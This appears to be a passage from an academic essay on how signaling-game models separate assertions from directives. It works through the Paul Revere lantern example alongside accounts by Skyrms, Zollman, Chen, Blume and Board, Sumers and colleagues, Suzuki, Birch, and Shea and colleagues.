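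In their worked case, the cue is on 20% of the time. Both channels then carry about 0.72 bits about the act by Skyrms's measure. Suppose the cue is off and the experimenter switches the working signal on 20% of the time. The organism acts whenever the signal is on. The ratio is 1/0.2 for acting and 1/0.8 for not acting, and their logarithms are about 2.32 and 0.32. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72 bits. The result is the same when the cue is on, so the working channel's average control is also 0.72 bits. Switching the duplicate signal on and off never affects the act, and its average control is 0. (The manuscript of *Signals that make a Difference* uses 0.8 instead of 0.2 as the probability of acting at one point, but its final figures are correct.)

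Calcott and colleagues answer the objection that a channel with no receiver does not belong in a signaling game by noting that evolution might connect it later, and by giving two examples in which both channels reach the receiver. In the first, the original channel always works, but the duplicate works only when a second cue is present. The receiver acts if either signal arrives. If the first cue is on half the time and the second has probability p, the duplicate's average control is p/2 bits and the original's is 1 − p/2. In the second example, the duplicate works when the second cue is present and the original works when it is absent. The duplicate's control is then p bits and the original's is 1 − p, so if the second cue is present 99% of the time, the duplicate has 0.99 bits of control and the original has 0.01. By Skyrms's measure, each signal carries 1 bit about the act in both examples,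 whatever p is.

Mutual information is the right measure of what an observer could learn from a signal. A predator that could detect the duplicate signal could predict the organism's behaviour as well as it could from the working one. Copies can also be useful inside an animal. In many species, the sensory system receives copies of movement commands, which help the animal tell whether it bumped into something or something bumped into it. Average control is better for explaining why the organism behaves differently in different environments, or for identifying which channel natural selection favoured for its effect on behaviour. For similar reasons, some researchers test communication between reinforcement learning agents by altering the signals and checking whether behaviour changes.

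However, average control can also miss the influence that signals have together. Skyrms's 2008 paper on multiple senders includes a game in which three senders observe the same state and the receiver follows the majority of their signals. The senders in his game sometimes make mistakes, but if they never did, all three signals would always agree, and changing any one of them would not change the majority. Each signal would therefore have an average control of 0, even though the three together completely determine the act. An experimenter would have to change at least two signals at once to detect their effect.

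Average control is still an improvement for a criterion that compares amounts, because a signal that has no effect on the receiver can hardly be an order to that receiver. But it does not resolve the ambiguity of the lanterns. The sexton and Revere share only one channel, and Calcott and colleagues find that average control equals Skyrms's measure in such cases. The lanterns carry 1 bit about how the British are coming and have 1 bit of control over what Revere does.

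## Holding the state or the act fixed across receivers

Adding a second receiver can break this tie. Kevin Zollman proposed such a game in *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011). As Chen describes it, a sender observes one of two states and sends one of two signals to each of two receivers, who must then perform different acts. The sender can send both receivers the same signal or different ones.

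Suppose Revere has a partner, William Dawes. One of them should ride out to raise the alarm while the other stays to guard the town. Dawes should ride if the British come by land, and Revere should ride if they come by sea. The belfry has two windows, and each man can see only one of them. The sexton hangs one or two lanterns in each window. The two attacks are equally likely, and all three men receive the same payoff.

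| | Revere stays, Dawes rides | Revere rides, Dawes stays | Both ride or both stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British come by land | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| British come by sea | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Chen's printed payoff function rewards the same pair of acts in both states, which must be a mistake. With those payoffs, Revere could always stay and Dawes could always ride, and neither would need a signal. The equilibria Chen describes require the opposite pair of acts in the second state, as in this table.

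### Same signal or same response

Chen describes two kinds of equilibrium in which the receivers always succeed. In an a-equilibrium ("a" for assertive), both receivers get the same signal and respond to it differently. In a d-equilibrium ("d" for directive), they get different signals and follow the same rule for responding.

| Equilibrium | British come by | Revere's window | Dawes's window | Revere | Dawes |
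|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Land | One lantern | One lantern | Stays | Rides |
| a | Sea | Two lanterns | Two lanterns | Rides | Stays |
| d | Land | One lantern | Two lanterns | Stays | Rides |
| d | Sea | Two lanterns | One lantern | Rides | Stays |

In the a-equilibrium, one lantern translates naturally as "the British are coming by land", and each man knows what he should do about it. In the d-equilibrium, one lantern seems to mean "stay" and two lanterns "ride".

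An observer could measure the difference by picking one of the windows at random each night and recording the state, the number of lanterns in that window, and what the man watching it does.

| Equilibrium | Chance of a land attack, given one lantern | Chance that the man stays, given one lantern | Bits about the state | Bits about the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| d | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

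Under Zollman's criterion, a signal is indicative if it carries perfect information only about the state, and imperative if it carries perfect information only about the act. The lanterns are therefore all indicative at the a-equilibrium and all imperative at the d-equilibrium. In effect, the criterion tests what stays constant, since an assertion stays linked to the state when the act varies from one receiver to another, and a directive stays linked to the act when the state varies.

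This asymmetry can arise even when the sender and receivers follow their rules without error. Zollman's signals can carry more bits about the act than about the state, unlike signals in a one-receiver game with deterministic rules, because the number of lanterns in a window at the d-equilibrium depends on both how the British are coming and whose window it is. At the a-equilibrium, a man's response to one lantern depends on which man he is.

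### Which equilibrium the players reach

Neither kind of equilibrium has an advantage in this game. In a strict equilibrium, each man must respond differently to one lantern and to two, since otherwise the sexton could change the lanterns in that man's window without affecting the outcome. Each man has two such rules, so there are four combinations. For each combination, only one rule for the sexton always succeeds, so there are four strict equilibria. The men follow opposite rules in two of them, which are a-equilibria, and the same rule in the other two, which are d-equilibria.

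If a modeller swaps the names "one lantern" and "two lanterns" for Dawes's window only, every a-equilibrium becomes a d-equilibrium and vice versa, but the payoffs stay the same. So if the three men learned by drawing balls from urns that started with equal numbers of each kind of ball, they would be just as likely to end up with assertions as with directives.

Small changes to the setting remove this balance. Public signals to receivers with different jobs favour assertions. If the belfry has a single window that both men can see, the sexton can't send them different signals, so only the a-equilibria remain. Private signals to interchangeable receivers favour directives. Suppose there are two windows, but the sexton signals to any two of a large number of riders, who have all learned the same rule and don't know which of the two jobs they have. They will always respond to the same signal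 in the same way, so only a d-equilibrium can succeed.

The second receiver also changes what the signals are for. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish coordinating an act with a state from coordinating two agents' acts with each other, and they expect many real cases to involve both, as Zollman's game does. If the state no longer mattered and the men succeeded whenever exactly one of them rode, Revere and Dawes could agree on fixed jobs and do without signals, but interchangeable riders would still need them. The sexton could hang one lantern for one rider and two for the other without checking what the British were doing. The lanterns would determine the riders' acts but carry no information about the British, so it would be hard to read them as anything but directives.

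### Averaging over the receivers

The criterion yields these results only if the observer averages over the two windows. At both equilibria, one lantern hangs in Revere's window if and only if the British come by land, and Revere stays if and only if he sees one lantern. His lanterns carry 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act, as in the original game, and so do Dawes's. Anyone who knows the players' rules and which window a lantern is in can work out both the state and the act. A signal together with its addressee is therefore as ambiguous between indicative and imperative as before.

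A defender of the criterion could reply that averaging separates what an expression means from what someone can learn from a particular use of it. Suppose an officer shouts "Advance!" to the cavalry only when the enemy is in the open, and to the infantry only when the enemy is in the woods. A spy who hears which troops the officer is addressing can infer where the enemy is, but "Advance!" is still an order.

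This is a good reply if the same signal goes to different receivers. In English, "Advance!" is the same word whoever hears it. But if the sexton used lanterns for Revere and flags for Dawes, no signal would reach both men, and there would be nothing to average. Even with lanterns in both windows, the verdict depends on treating one lantern in Revere's window as the same signal as one lantern in Dawes's.

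Two experiments would show whether that matters in practice. In one, a choirboy switches the lanterns between the windows. In the other, Revere and Dawes swap posts and take over each other's jobs, but each keeps following his old rule.

| Equilibrium | Payoff if the lanterns are in the wrong windows | Payoff if the men swap jobs |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

At the a-equilibrium, the choirboy does no harm because both windows have the same number of lanterns, but at the d-equilibrium he sends each man the other's orders. If the men swap jobs, they do no harm at the d-equilibrium because they follow the same rule, but at the a-equilibrium each man draws the wrong conclusion about what to do. So the difference between the two equilibria is real, as long as the same signals can reach either man.

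The classification also depends on which receivers the observer includes. Suppose an officer shouts "Charge!" to ten soldiers when the time is right and "Hold!" when it is not. Nine obey, but the tenth is a drummer who always stays back. "Charge!" then carries perfect information about whether the time is right, but not about what a soldier who hears it will do, so it is indicative by the criterion. Without the drummer, it would carry perfect information about both and be neither indicative nor imperative. It seems wrong that including the drummer should change how we classify the signal to the other nine soldiers.

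Requiring perfect information creates another problem. If the modeller divides land attacks into those by a north road and those by a south road, one lantern at the a-equilibrium no longer identifies the state, so it stops being indicative. A criterion that compared amounts of information would handle this case better, since the lanterns would still carry 1 bit about the state and none about the act.

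### Both kinds of signal in one equilibrium

Chen objects that no a-equilibrium or d-equilibrium contains both assertions and directives. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) similarly objects that Lewis's criterion gives every signal in a system the same status, even though some systems surely have both kinds.

Zollman attributes the problem to the size of the game, not to the test. Suppose the British sometimes search the town for weapons instead of attacking. If they start in the north, Revere should hide the powder and Dawes the muskets. If they start in the south, the two men should swap tasks. The sexton signals attacks as at the a-equilibrium, with one lantern in each window for land and two in each for sea. For a search, he hangs three lanterns for whoever should hide the powder and four for whoever should hide the muskets.

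One and two lanterns each go with a single state and two acts, so they are indicative. Three and four lanterns each go with a single act and two states, so they are imperative. This is a strict equilibrium, because each man has a different act for each number of lanterns, and any player who alone changed his rule would cause a failure in some state. The assertions are about attacks and the directives are about hiding weapons, so Chen designs another game in which assertions and directives share their content.

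A larger game does not help when there is only one receiver. If that receiver follows a deterministic rule, every signal determines the act, so no signal can be indicative. A signal is imperative whenever the sender uses it in more than one state, which may only reflect how finely the modeller has divided the states. The original lanterns determine both the state and the act, so they are neither indicative nor imperative. Revere on different nights could be treated as several receivers, but only if something besides the lanterns made him act differently.

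### When players don't know each other's signals

Blume and Board give every signal both an indicative and an imperative meaning, rather than sorting signals into assertions and directives. The indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender uses the signal, and the imperative meaning is the act it brings about. Both are definite in Lewis's lantern game, but Blume and Board show that this changes when the players have private information about their language competence, that is, which signals a sender can send and which a receiver can tell apart.

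Their first example is easily restated with lanterns. The size of the British force is a number between 0 and 1, with every size equally likely. Revere chooses how many men to call out, on the same scale, and both he and the sexton lose the square of the difference between the two numbers. The sexton can always leave the belfry dark, but he has a lantern on only half of all nights, and Revere does not know which nights.

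When the sexton has a lantern, he leaves the belfry dark if the force is smaller than some cutoff c and hangs the lantern if it is larger. Revere's best response to either signal is to call out the average size of the force given that signal. If he sees a lantern, this is (c + 1)/2. If the belfry is dark, there may be no lantern, in which case the average is ½, or the force may be below the cutoff, in which case the average is c/2. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

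a₀ = (½ × ½ + ½c × ½c) / (½ + ½c).

At the cutoff, the sexton must be indifferent between the two signals, so c has to lie halfway between a₀ and (c + 1)/2. The solution is c = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Revere calls out about 0.427 if the belfry is dark and 0.809 if he sees a lantern.

| | Possible sizes of the force when the belfry is dark | Average size | Number Revere calls out |
|---|---|---|---|
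| Sexton has a lantern | 0 to 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.427 |
| Sexton has no lantern | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.427 |

The dark belfry always leads to the same act, but what it indicates about the force depends on whether the sexton had a lantern. Revere's response is a compromise between 0.309 and 0.5, and he would change it if he learned whether the sexton had one. Blume and Board call this a distortion of indicative meaning. The lantern's meaning is not distorted in this way, because Revere can see that the sexton had one.

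The dark belfry still has a kind of exact meaning. Revere knows the sexton's rule, so he knows that either the force is smaller than 0.618 or there is no lantern. But he cannot separate the information about the force, which affects the payoffs, from the information about the sexton's equipment. The average loss is about 0.061, compared with 0.052 if Revere always knew whether the sexton had a lantern and 0.083 if they had no signals.

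Imperative meaning can be distorted too. In Blume and Board's second example, the sexton always has one lantern and on some nights has a second, and Revere sometimes learns whether the sexton has the second one. When the sexton has both, he leaves the belfry dark for a small force, hangs two lanterns for a medium force and hangs one for a large force. If he has the second lantern half the time, and Revere learns half the time whether he has it, then under Blume and Board's equation the boundary between a dark belfry and two lanterns is about 0.347.

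If the belfry is dark, Revere calls out 0.174 if he knows that the sexton has both lanterns, and 0.219 if he doesn't know how many the sexton has. A sexton with both lanterns doesn't know which response a dark belfry will produce. If the force is 0.34, the sexton leaves the belfry dark, but he would hang two lanterns if he learned that Revere knew he had both.

Meanings can be distorted even when the players use their signals optimally. Blume and Board prove that when the players have the same interests, a sender in an optimal equilibrium uses every available signal, and each leads to a different act. If every set of signals that includes silence has some chance of being the available one, all optimal equilibria distort indicative meaning. The proof considers a sender who leaves one signal unused. Starting to use it in a few states would give the receiver useful information. The receiver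 would have to adjust the response slightly, but this would barely lower payoffs in the cases where other senders already used the signal, because the old response was the best one for those cases.

*Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* (Blume and Board, 2013) considers players who are also unsure what the other knows about their language. When the players have common interests, this further uncertainty may lead them to use their language less than optimally, but by itself it lowers their average payoff very little.

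By Zollman's test, the dark belfry in the first example looks like a directive, because it always leads Revere to call out 0.427 while the forces it indicates vary with the sexton's equipment. This result is odd, since the sexton may have left the belfry dark only because he had no lantern. Revere responds the same way whether or not the sexton had one, because he can't tell the two cases apart. An act can therefore stay constant across states because the receiver is ignorant, even if no one has told him what to do.

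## Who observes the state and who holds the goal

In the lantern game, the state alone determines what Revere should do. If the best act also depends on a goal, one man may know the state while the other knows the goal. What the sexton can usefully signal then depends on what each man already knows.

### A game with a state and a goal

Suppose Revere must go either to the road or to the shore. On some nights his task is to meet the British, and on others he is carrying letters and has to avoid them. The British are equally likely to take either route, and whichever they take, Revere is equally likely to have either task. Both men receive 1 if Revere goes to the right place and 0 if he doesn't.

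| | Revere has to meet the British | Revere has to avoid the British |
|---|---|---|
| British come by land | Road | Shore |
| British come by sea | Shore | Road |

Suppose first that the sexton sees the British but only Revere knows his task. The sexton can't tell Revere where to go, because he doesn't know which place is right. He can only report the route, and if he does, Revere always succeeds. One lantern then carries 1 bit about the state but nothing about the act, since Revere goes to the road on half the nights when he sees one lantern. The signal is an assertion by Zollman's test, even though there is only one receiver.

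If the sexton knows both the route and the task and Revere knows neither, there are four possible combinations. With only two signals, the sexton does best to name the place, because Revere then always succeeds. If Revere learned only the route or only the task, he would be right half the time. With four signals, the sexton could report both the route and the task and let Revere work out the place, but the payoff would be no higher.

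The sexton might instead know the task while Revere can see the British for himself, so the sexton only needs to signal "meet them" or "avoid them". These are imperatives in English, but they carry no information about whether Revere will go to the road or the shore. They would carry 1 bit about the act if the modeller described the acts as meeting and avoiding.

Finally, suppose the only thing Revere doesn't know is what the sexton needs, say food or firewood, and Revere can bring either. One lantern then translates equally well as "I need food" or "bring food", as in the original game. Begging by young birds raises the same problem.

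| What the sexton signals | Signals | Bits about the state | Bits about the goal | Bits about the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The route, when Revere knows the task | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The place, when Revere knows neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The route and the task, when Revere knows neither | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The task, when Revere sees the route | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The sexton's own need | 2 | No separate state | 1 | 1 |

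As long as the modeller keeps the task separate from the state, naming the place looks like a pure directive, because the lanterns determine the act but reveal neither the route nor the task. If the modeller counts the task as one more fact that the sexton observes, there are four states, and one lantern narrows them down to two. It then carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act, so the two amounts are equal again.

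Reporting the route and naming the place still differ in practice. Suppose Revere's task changes after the sexton has gone home, and only Revere finds out. Revere can still work out where to go if the sexton has reported the route, but if the sexton has named the place, following that instruction will take Revere to the wrong one.

### When the receiver has to act again

Revere may also have to rely on one signal for several nights. Suppose his task stays the same all week, but the sexton signals only on the first night. From the second night on, Revere can see the British for himself. If the sexton named the place, Revere is right on the first night and half the time after that. If the sexton reported the task, Revere has to guess on the first night but is always right afterwards. Over H nights, the average payoffs are

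naming the place: (1/H) × 1 + (1 − 1/H) × ½,
reporting the task: (1/H) × ½ + (1 − 1/H) × 1.

The two are equal over two nights, and reporting the task is better over three or more.

In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues study this trade-off in a larger model. A speaker knows the reward of each option and says one thing to a listener, who then makes H choices alone. The speaker knows which options the listener will have for the first choice but not for the later ones. In their example, the options are mushrooms of nine kinds, with six features between them, such as being green or striped. A mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its features.

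An instruction names one kind of mushroom. The listener picks it if it is there and otherwise chooses at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue, and the listener uses it to estimate which mushroom is best. With five possible values for each feature, there are 30 descriptions. The speaker chooses what to say by its usefulness,

U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future),

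where U(present) is the listener's expected reward from the first choice and U(future) the expected reward from a later one.

Each choice is among three different kinds, which gives 84 possible sets. Any one kind appears in only 28 of these, so if all the sets are equally likely, an instruction is no help in two thirds of later choices. For a single choice, instructions earned an average reward of 1.75, the highest possible. Over longer horizons, descriptions did better. In one simulation, when the horizon was short, the speaker concentrated on the spotted red mushroom, which the listener could pick straight away. When the horizon was long enough, the speaker described the value of green instead, although this made no difference to the first choice. According to *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), which uses the same set-up, speakers who can use descriptions use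 only descriptions once the horizon, H, is above 2.

A listener can also learn something general from an instruction. Sumers and colleagues model a listener who asks which rewards would have made the instruction worth giving. For example, if the sexton sent Revere to the shore and Revere later hears that the British came by land that night, he can infer that his task is to avoid them. In an online experiment, the speaker model predicted what people said, and the listener model recovered the rewards they had in mind.

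The model helps to explain why a speaker would want both indicative and imperative signals, but not what makes a signal indicative or imperative, because the meanings are fixed in advance. Its descriptions can also be about either states or goals, with the same equations in both cases. The value of green is a fact about mushrooms for a forager, but it is a fact about the speaker's preferences when people tell artificial agents what they want, which is the application that interests Sumers and colleagues.

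### What an instruction reveals about the sender

A sender may also have private information about the receiver. Suzuki (2017), in *Directives, expressives, and motivation*, models a supervisor who knows the state but is unsure whether her agent knows it too. Her trust, p, is the probability she assigns to his knowing it, and only she knows its value. The agent chooses a method and how much effort to put in. Each state has one right method. There is also a safe method, which is less productive than the right one but better than a wrong one. Both want high output, but the agent finds effort more unpleasant if he thinks the supervisor doesn't trust him.

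Suzuki calls a signal directive if it reveals the state exactly, and expressive if it reveals something about the supervisor's trust. A signal can be both. Because each state has one right method, telling the agent the state amounts to telling him what to do, so a directive in this sense could equally be an assertion. The supervisor can instead say something like "I trust you", which tells the agent nothing about the state.

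She always wants the agent to feel trusted, so praise alone is not credible. It becomes credible if she also withholds her advice, because withholding it is risky unless the agent already knows the state. In what Suzuki calls a simple expressive equilibrium, she gives directives if her trust is below some cutoff and says "I trust you" if it is above. Directives then reveal a lack of trust and reduce the agent's effort.

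For instance, suppose there are ten equally likely states and every level of trust is equally likely. An effort of e produces 2e with the right method, a fifth of that with the safe method and nothing with a wrong one. The agent's cost is e²/2 − pe, and he has to estimate p from what the supervisor says. If q is the cutoff, a directive leads to an output of 4 + q. "I trust you" leads to 5 + q if the agent knows the state and 0.36 + 0.2q if he does not. The supervisor is indifferent at the cutoff, so

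4 + q = q(5 + q) + (1 − q)(0.36 + 0.2q),

which gives a q of about 0.81. A directive carries about 3.3 bits about the state and "I trust you" carries none, but she withholds the 3.3 bits only if she is at least 81% sure that the agent has them already.

In another equilibrium, the supervisor always gives directives, and they reveal nothing about her trust. Suzuki argues that this equilibrium is fragile. Whenever a simple expressive equilibrium exists, a supervisor with enough trust could break the convention by saying "I have no suggestion since I trust you", and the agent would have reason to believe her.

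In this model, describing the situation would be no more tactful than giving an order, because either way the supervisor reveals her doubt by telling the agent something he would already know if he were competent. An agent who does know the state learns from a directive only what she thinks of him. To find out whether people resent orders more than descriptions, a model would need states in which several methods are reasonable, so that the supervisor could reveal the state without specifying which method to use.

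### Following the grammar of human languages

These models classify signals by what the players know. Franke prefers linguists' criteria for clause types, which come from linguistic typology, the comparison of languages. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* supports this partly by pointing out that nearly all languages distinguish basic speech acts such as asserting and directing.

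Franke offers two simple models. One separates assertions from directives by their semantic denotation (what the signals stand for), and the other by their pragmatic effect (what a speaker does by using them). Franke argues that the second approach needs more than the standard techniques, because giving a directive changes the situation between speaker and hearer. To account for this, a model has to let meanings evolve together with norms.

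The lantern game shows what a norm could add. Suppose the militia fines Revere for disobeying an order but not for ignoring a report. One night the lanterns point to the road, but Revere has seen that he is needed at the shore. If the lanterns are a report, he goes to the shore and receives 1. If they are an order and the fine is more than 1, he does better to go to the road. His payoff now depends on the signal as well as on the state and the act, which the standard game does not allow. The two kinds of signal lead to different behaviour only when the sexton makes a mistake, so someone who watched only on nights when he made none could not tell a report from an order.

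Typology can't replace a functional criterion altogether, though. To identify the imperative in an unfamiliar language, a linguist has to find out which form people use to tell each other what to do, and that requires some idea of what telling someone what to do is. Typology adds evidence about how languages express the distinction. Chen notes that many languages, though not all, have special word forms for imperatives, and that English imperatives have no explicit subject.

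### A signal with a marker

Chen's Marked Signaling Game models two features of language: a part of the signal that marks it as indicative or imperative, and content that both kinds of signal can share. It isn't meant to model grammatical mood in full. The state has three components, A, B and C, each with two equally likely values. The sender sees A and B, and the receiver sees C. The signal has two components, N and M, each with two values.

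Chen's abstract components can be interpreted using the state-and-goal game. A is whether the British are sending an army or a patrol, B is their route, and C is Revere's task. Revere must go to meet an army whatever his task is, but whether he should meet or avoid a patrol depends on his task. With these labels, Chen's payoffs are as follows.

| A: force | B: route | C: Revere's task | Payoff if he goes to the road | Payoff if he goes to the shore |
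|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Land | Meet | 1 | 0 |
| Army | Land | Avoid | 1 | 0 |
| Army | Sea | Meet | 0 | 1 |
| Army | Sea | Avoid | 0 | 1 |
| Patrol | Land | Meet | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol | Land | Avoid | 0 | 1 |
| Patrol | Sea | Meet | 0 | 1 |
| Patrol | Sea | Avoid | 1 | 0 |

The sexton can choose the colour of the lanterns, white or red (N), and their number (M). In one equilibrium, white means an army and red means a patrol, while one lantern means land and two mean sea.

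| Signal | What the sexton has seen | Revere's act if his task is to meet | Revere's act if his task is to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white lantern | Army by land | Road | Road |
| Two white lanterns | Army by sea | Shore | Shore |
| One red lantern | Patrol by land | Road | Shore |
| Two red lanterns | Patrol by sea | Shore | Road |

One lantern has the content that the British are coming by land, whether it is white or red. Revere can decide what to do from the number of lanterns alone if they are white, but he also has to consider his task if they are red. Chen therefore treats white as an imperative marker and red as an indicative marker.

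Without colour, the sexton would have only two signals, and Revere could succeed at most three quarters of the time, because the four things the sexton may see call for four different responses. For the same reason, a perfect equilibrium needs a different signal for each of the four. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the signals. Chen calls 8 of these equilibria non-cross-cutting, meaning that each component of the signal tracks exactly one component of the state. The other 16 are cross-cutting. In Chen's example, one white lantern still means land, but one red lantern means sea.

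Colour still distinguishes an army from a patrol in this example, so the signals have a marker even though the number of lanterns has no fixed meaning. Of the 16 cross-cutting equilibria, 8 have a component that tracks the size of the force. So 16 of all 24 equilibria have a marker, but only 8 have both a marker and shared content.

Chen simulated the game with the urn scheme of reinforcement learning. Among the runs that reached either kind of equilibrium, about one third ended at a non-cross-cutting one. This matches their share of the equilibria, which suggests that the players didn't favour signals with meaningful parts. Players with a separate urn for each of the four signals would treat them as unrelated, so one red lantern would have no more in common with one white lantern than with two white ones. The simulations show that players can arrive at a marked language, but they don't explain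 why so many human languages are marked. Players who generalised from white lanterns to red ones might reach a marked language more often.

### Is the marker just another report?

Chen considers the objection that every signal in this game is indicative. White lanterns always go with an army and red ones with a patrol, so the colour could simply indicate the size of the force. On this view, one white lantern means "an army is coming by land", and Revere works out the rest.

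Chen accepts this interpretation as legitimate and claims only that another plausible one draws the distinction. The amounts of information give limited support to that other interpretation. With red lanterns, the number carries 1 bit about the route and none about the act, as when the sexton reported the route to a Revere who knew his task. With white lanterns, it carries 1 bit about each, as in the original lantern game. The marker therefore separates signals that are only indicative from signals that could be indicative or imperative. The game has no signal like naming the place, which determined the act but left open what the sexton had observed.

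The content that the white and red lanterns share also differs from what Chen's "The door is closed" and "Close the door" share. People usually say "Close the door" because the door is open, but one lantern, white or red, means that the British are already coming by land. One white lantern is closer to "The British are coming by land, so go" than to an order to bring something about.

Chen also suggests making the objection less attractive by changing the game so that the receiver first decides whether to consult C. Suppose Revere's task is in a sealed letter, and the time lost in opening it lowers each man's payoff by 0.2. Their average payoff is 0.9 if he opens it only when the lanterns are red, 0.8 if he always opens it, and 0.75 if he never does. The colour now affects a separate act, opening the letter, and white can mean "don't open the letter".

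This improves on Huttegger's game, where deliberation affected only the payoffs. Here Revere opens the letter because he needs what is in it. But white can still mean "an army is coming", and the colour carries 1 bit about the size of the force and 1 bit about whether Revere opens the letter. Chen's extension adds an imperative reading of the marker but keeps the indicative one, so the marker becomes ambiguous in the same way as the original lanterns.

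## Which states and acts keep a signal in use

When Revere reads the familiar code backwards, one lantern still carries information about how the British are coming and how he will respond, but neither he nor the sender has any reason to keep using the signal. Shea and colleagues therefore distinguish a signal's informational content from its functional content, the states that help explain why the sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do. They regard both as useful. Functional content is especially helpful for explaining how a signal can be false, which is hard to do with information alone.

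### False signals

Suppose the sexton normally hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, but occasionally hangs one when they are coming by sea. Most people would call the signal false on those nights. On Skyrms's account it can't be false, because one lantern no longer rules out an attack by sea. This illustrates Birch's objection that Skyrms's propositions can never be false.

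Birch rejects the simple remedy of treating a state as ruled out once its probability falls to 1%, partly because of an argument from the philosopher Fred Dretske. If two claims are each 99% likely given a signal, the probability that both are true may be only 98%. Under this rule, the signal's content could then include each claim but not the claim that both are true.

Birch instead asks what the signal would rule out at the nearest separating equilibrium, where every state has its own signal. If the game has such equilibria, the nearest is roughly the one closest to the players' current strategies. If it has none, the nearest is the one created by the smallest change to the game's parameters. In the careless sexton's case, the nearest separating equilibrium is the familiar code, so one lantern means that the British are coming by land, and it is false when they come by sea.

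Birch tests this on the Philip Sidney game, named after an Elizabethan poet who, as he lay dying, is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. The sender is either healthy or needy and can signal to ask a donor for water. The sender loses c by signaling, and the donor loses d by giving water. The water is worth a to a needy sender and a smaller amount, b, to a healthy one. The sender and donor are related to degree r, so the sender also loses r × d when the donor gives water.

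An equilibrium in which only needy senders signal requires a ≥ c + rd ≥ b. If b is larger than c + rd, healthy senders have an incentive to signal too, and the players may reach a hybrid equilibrium, in which needy senders always signal, healthy senders sometimes do, and the donor sometimes responds. The signal then rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account.

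For example, let a = 0.8, b = 0.5, c = 0.2, d = 0.3 and r = 0.5. Then c + rd is 0.35, which is too low for honest signaling, but raising the cost of the signal from 0.2 to 0.35 would bring the sum to 0.5, which is enough. The opposite code, in which only healthy senders signal, needs rd − c to be at least 0.5, and it is −0.05. Honest signaling of need is therefore much closer to its threshold, falling short by 0.15 rather than 0.55. The signal means "I am needy", and a healthy sender who uses it is lying.

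Birch's account has trouble when there are fewer signals than states. Suppose there are 100 states and 99 signals, of which 98 identify one state each and the last covers the remaining two. An extra signal would make several separating equilibria possible, and none of them is clearly the nearest, so the account gives no content to signals that are almost perfectly reliable. Treating the last two states as one would solve this, but Birch offers no rule for dividing up the states, and a modeller who may merge them freely can turn almost any equilibrium into a separating one.

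### Calculating functional content

Birch avoids defining content by a signal's function, because a healthy sender who lies is not malfunctioning. Shea and colleagues appeal to function, but they base it on what both parties gain, so their account can also allow for successful liars.

They require an equilibrium maintained by a selection process such as evolution or learning. The receiver must also respond differently to the signal than to at least one other signal. If both conditions hold, the calculation has three steps.

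1. Find each party's baseline, which is the average payoff when there are no signals and the receiver always performs whichever single act is best overall.
2. Find the states in which the sender uses the signal and both parties receive more than their baselines. All other states get an entry of 0.
3. For each remaining state, take the smaller of the two parties' gains over their baselines and multiply it by the probability of the state given the signal. Divide each result by their total, so that the entries sum to 1.

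If the receiver sometimes responds to the signal with one act and sometimes with another, the gains are averages over those acts. In symbols, the figure for a state before the final division is

x(state) = p(state | signal) × Σ p(act | signal) × min[receiver's gain, sender's gain],

where the sum runs over the acts.

In the original lantern game, the baseline is ½. One lantern appears only when the British come by land, and both men then receive a payoff of 1. The one-lantern signal's functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, the same as its informational content in Shea and colleagues' notation.

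The two differ in an example with three states but only two signals. Suppose the British are equally likely to come by the north road, by the south road or by sea, and Revere can wait for them at either of two bridges or at the harbour. Both men receive these payoffs.

| | Revere at the north bridge | Revere at the south bridge | Revere at the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| British come by the north road | 7 | 0 | 2 |
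| British come by the south road | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| British come by sea | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The two men do best if they use one lantern for either road and two for the sea. Revere goes to the north bridge when he sees one lantern and to the harbour when he sees two. One lantern has the informational content ⟨½, ½, 0⟩, which means "by the north road or the south road".

Without signals, Revere would average about 3.67 at either bridge and get 4 at the harbour, so the baseline is 4. When he sees one lantern and goes to the north bridge, he gains 3 if the British come by the north road and nothing if they come by the south road. The functional content of one lantern is therefore ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "by the north road".

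Half the time, one lantern appears when the British are on the south road, so by this definition it is then false. It follows from Shea and colleagues' own figures that false content is already present here, although they say it first appears in a later example, about mating. This is awkward, because the sexton is not lying or making a mistake. He and Revere are cooperating as well as they can with two signals.

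The result also depends on payoffs that neither man receives at the equilibrium. If Revere were to receive 1 instead of 2 for waiting at the harbour while the British came by the north road, neither man's behaviour or actual payoff would change. But the baseline would fall to about 3.67, and the south road would count as a small gain. The functional content of one lantern would become about ⟨0.91, 0.09, 0⟩, or "by the north road or the south road", and the lantern would no longer be false. An explanation of why people use signals can reasonably consider what they would do without them, but it is less reasonable for a small change in that comparison to decide whether a cooperative sender is telling the truth.

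### A false signal that benefits the sender

The mating example is more convincing. A male is of high or low quality, and a female can accept or refuse him. Her payoff is 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. His payoff is 2 if she accepts him and 1 if she doesn't. He can make a display, which lowers his payoff by ¼ if his quality is high and by ½ if it is low.

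In one equilibrium, every high-quality male displays, some low-quality males do too, and females accept half of those who display and none of the others. Females mix their responses this way only if half of the displaying males are high-quality. For example, if a quarter of all males are high-quality, a third of the low-quality males must display.

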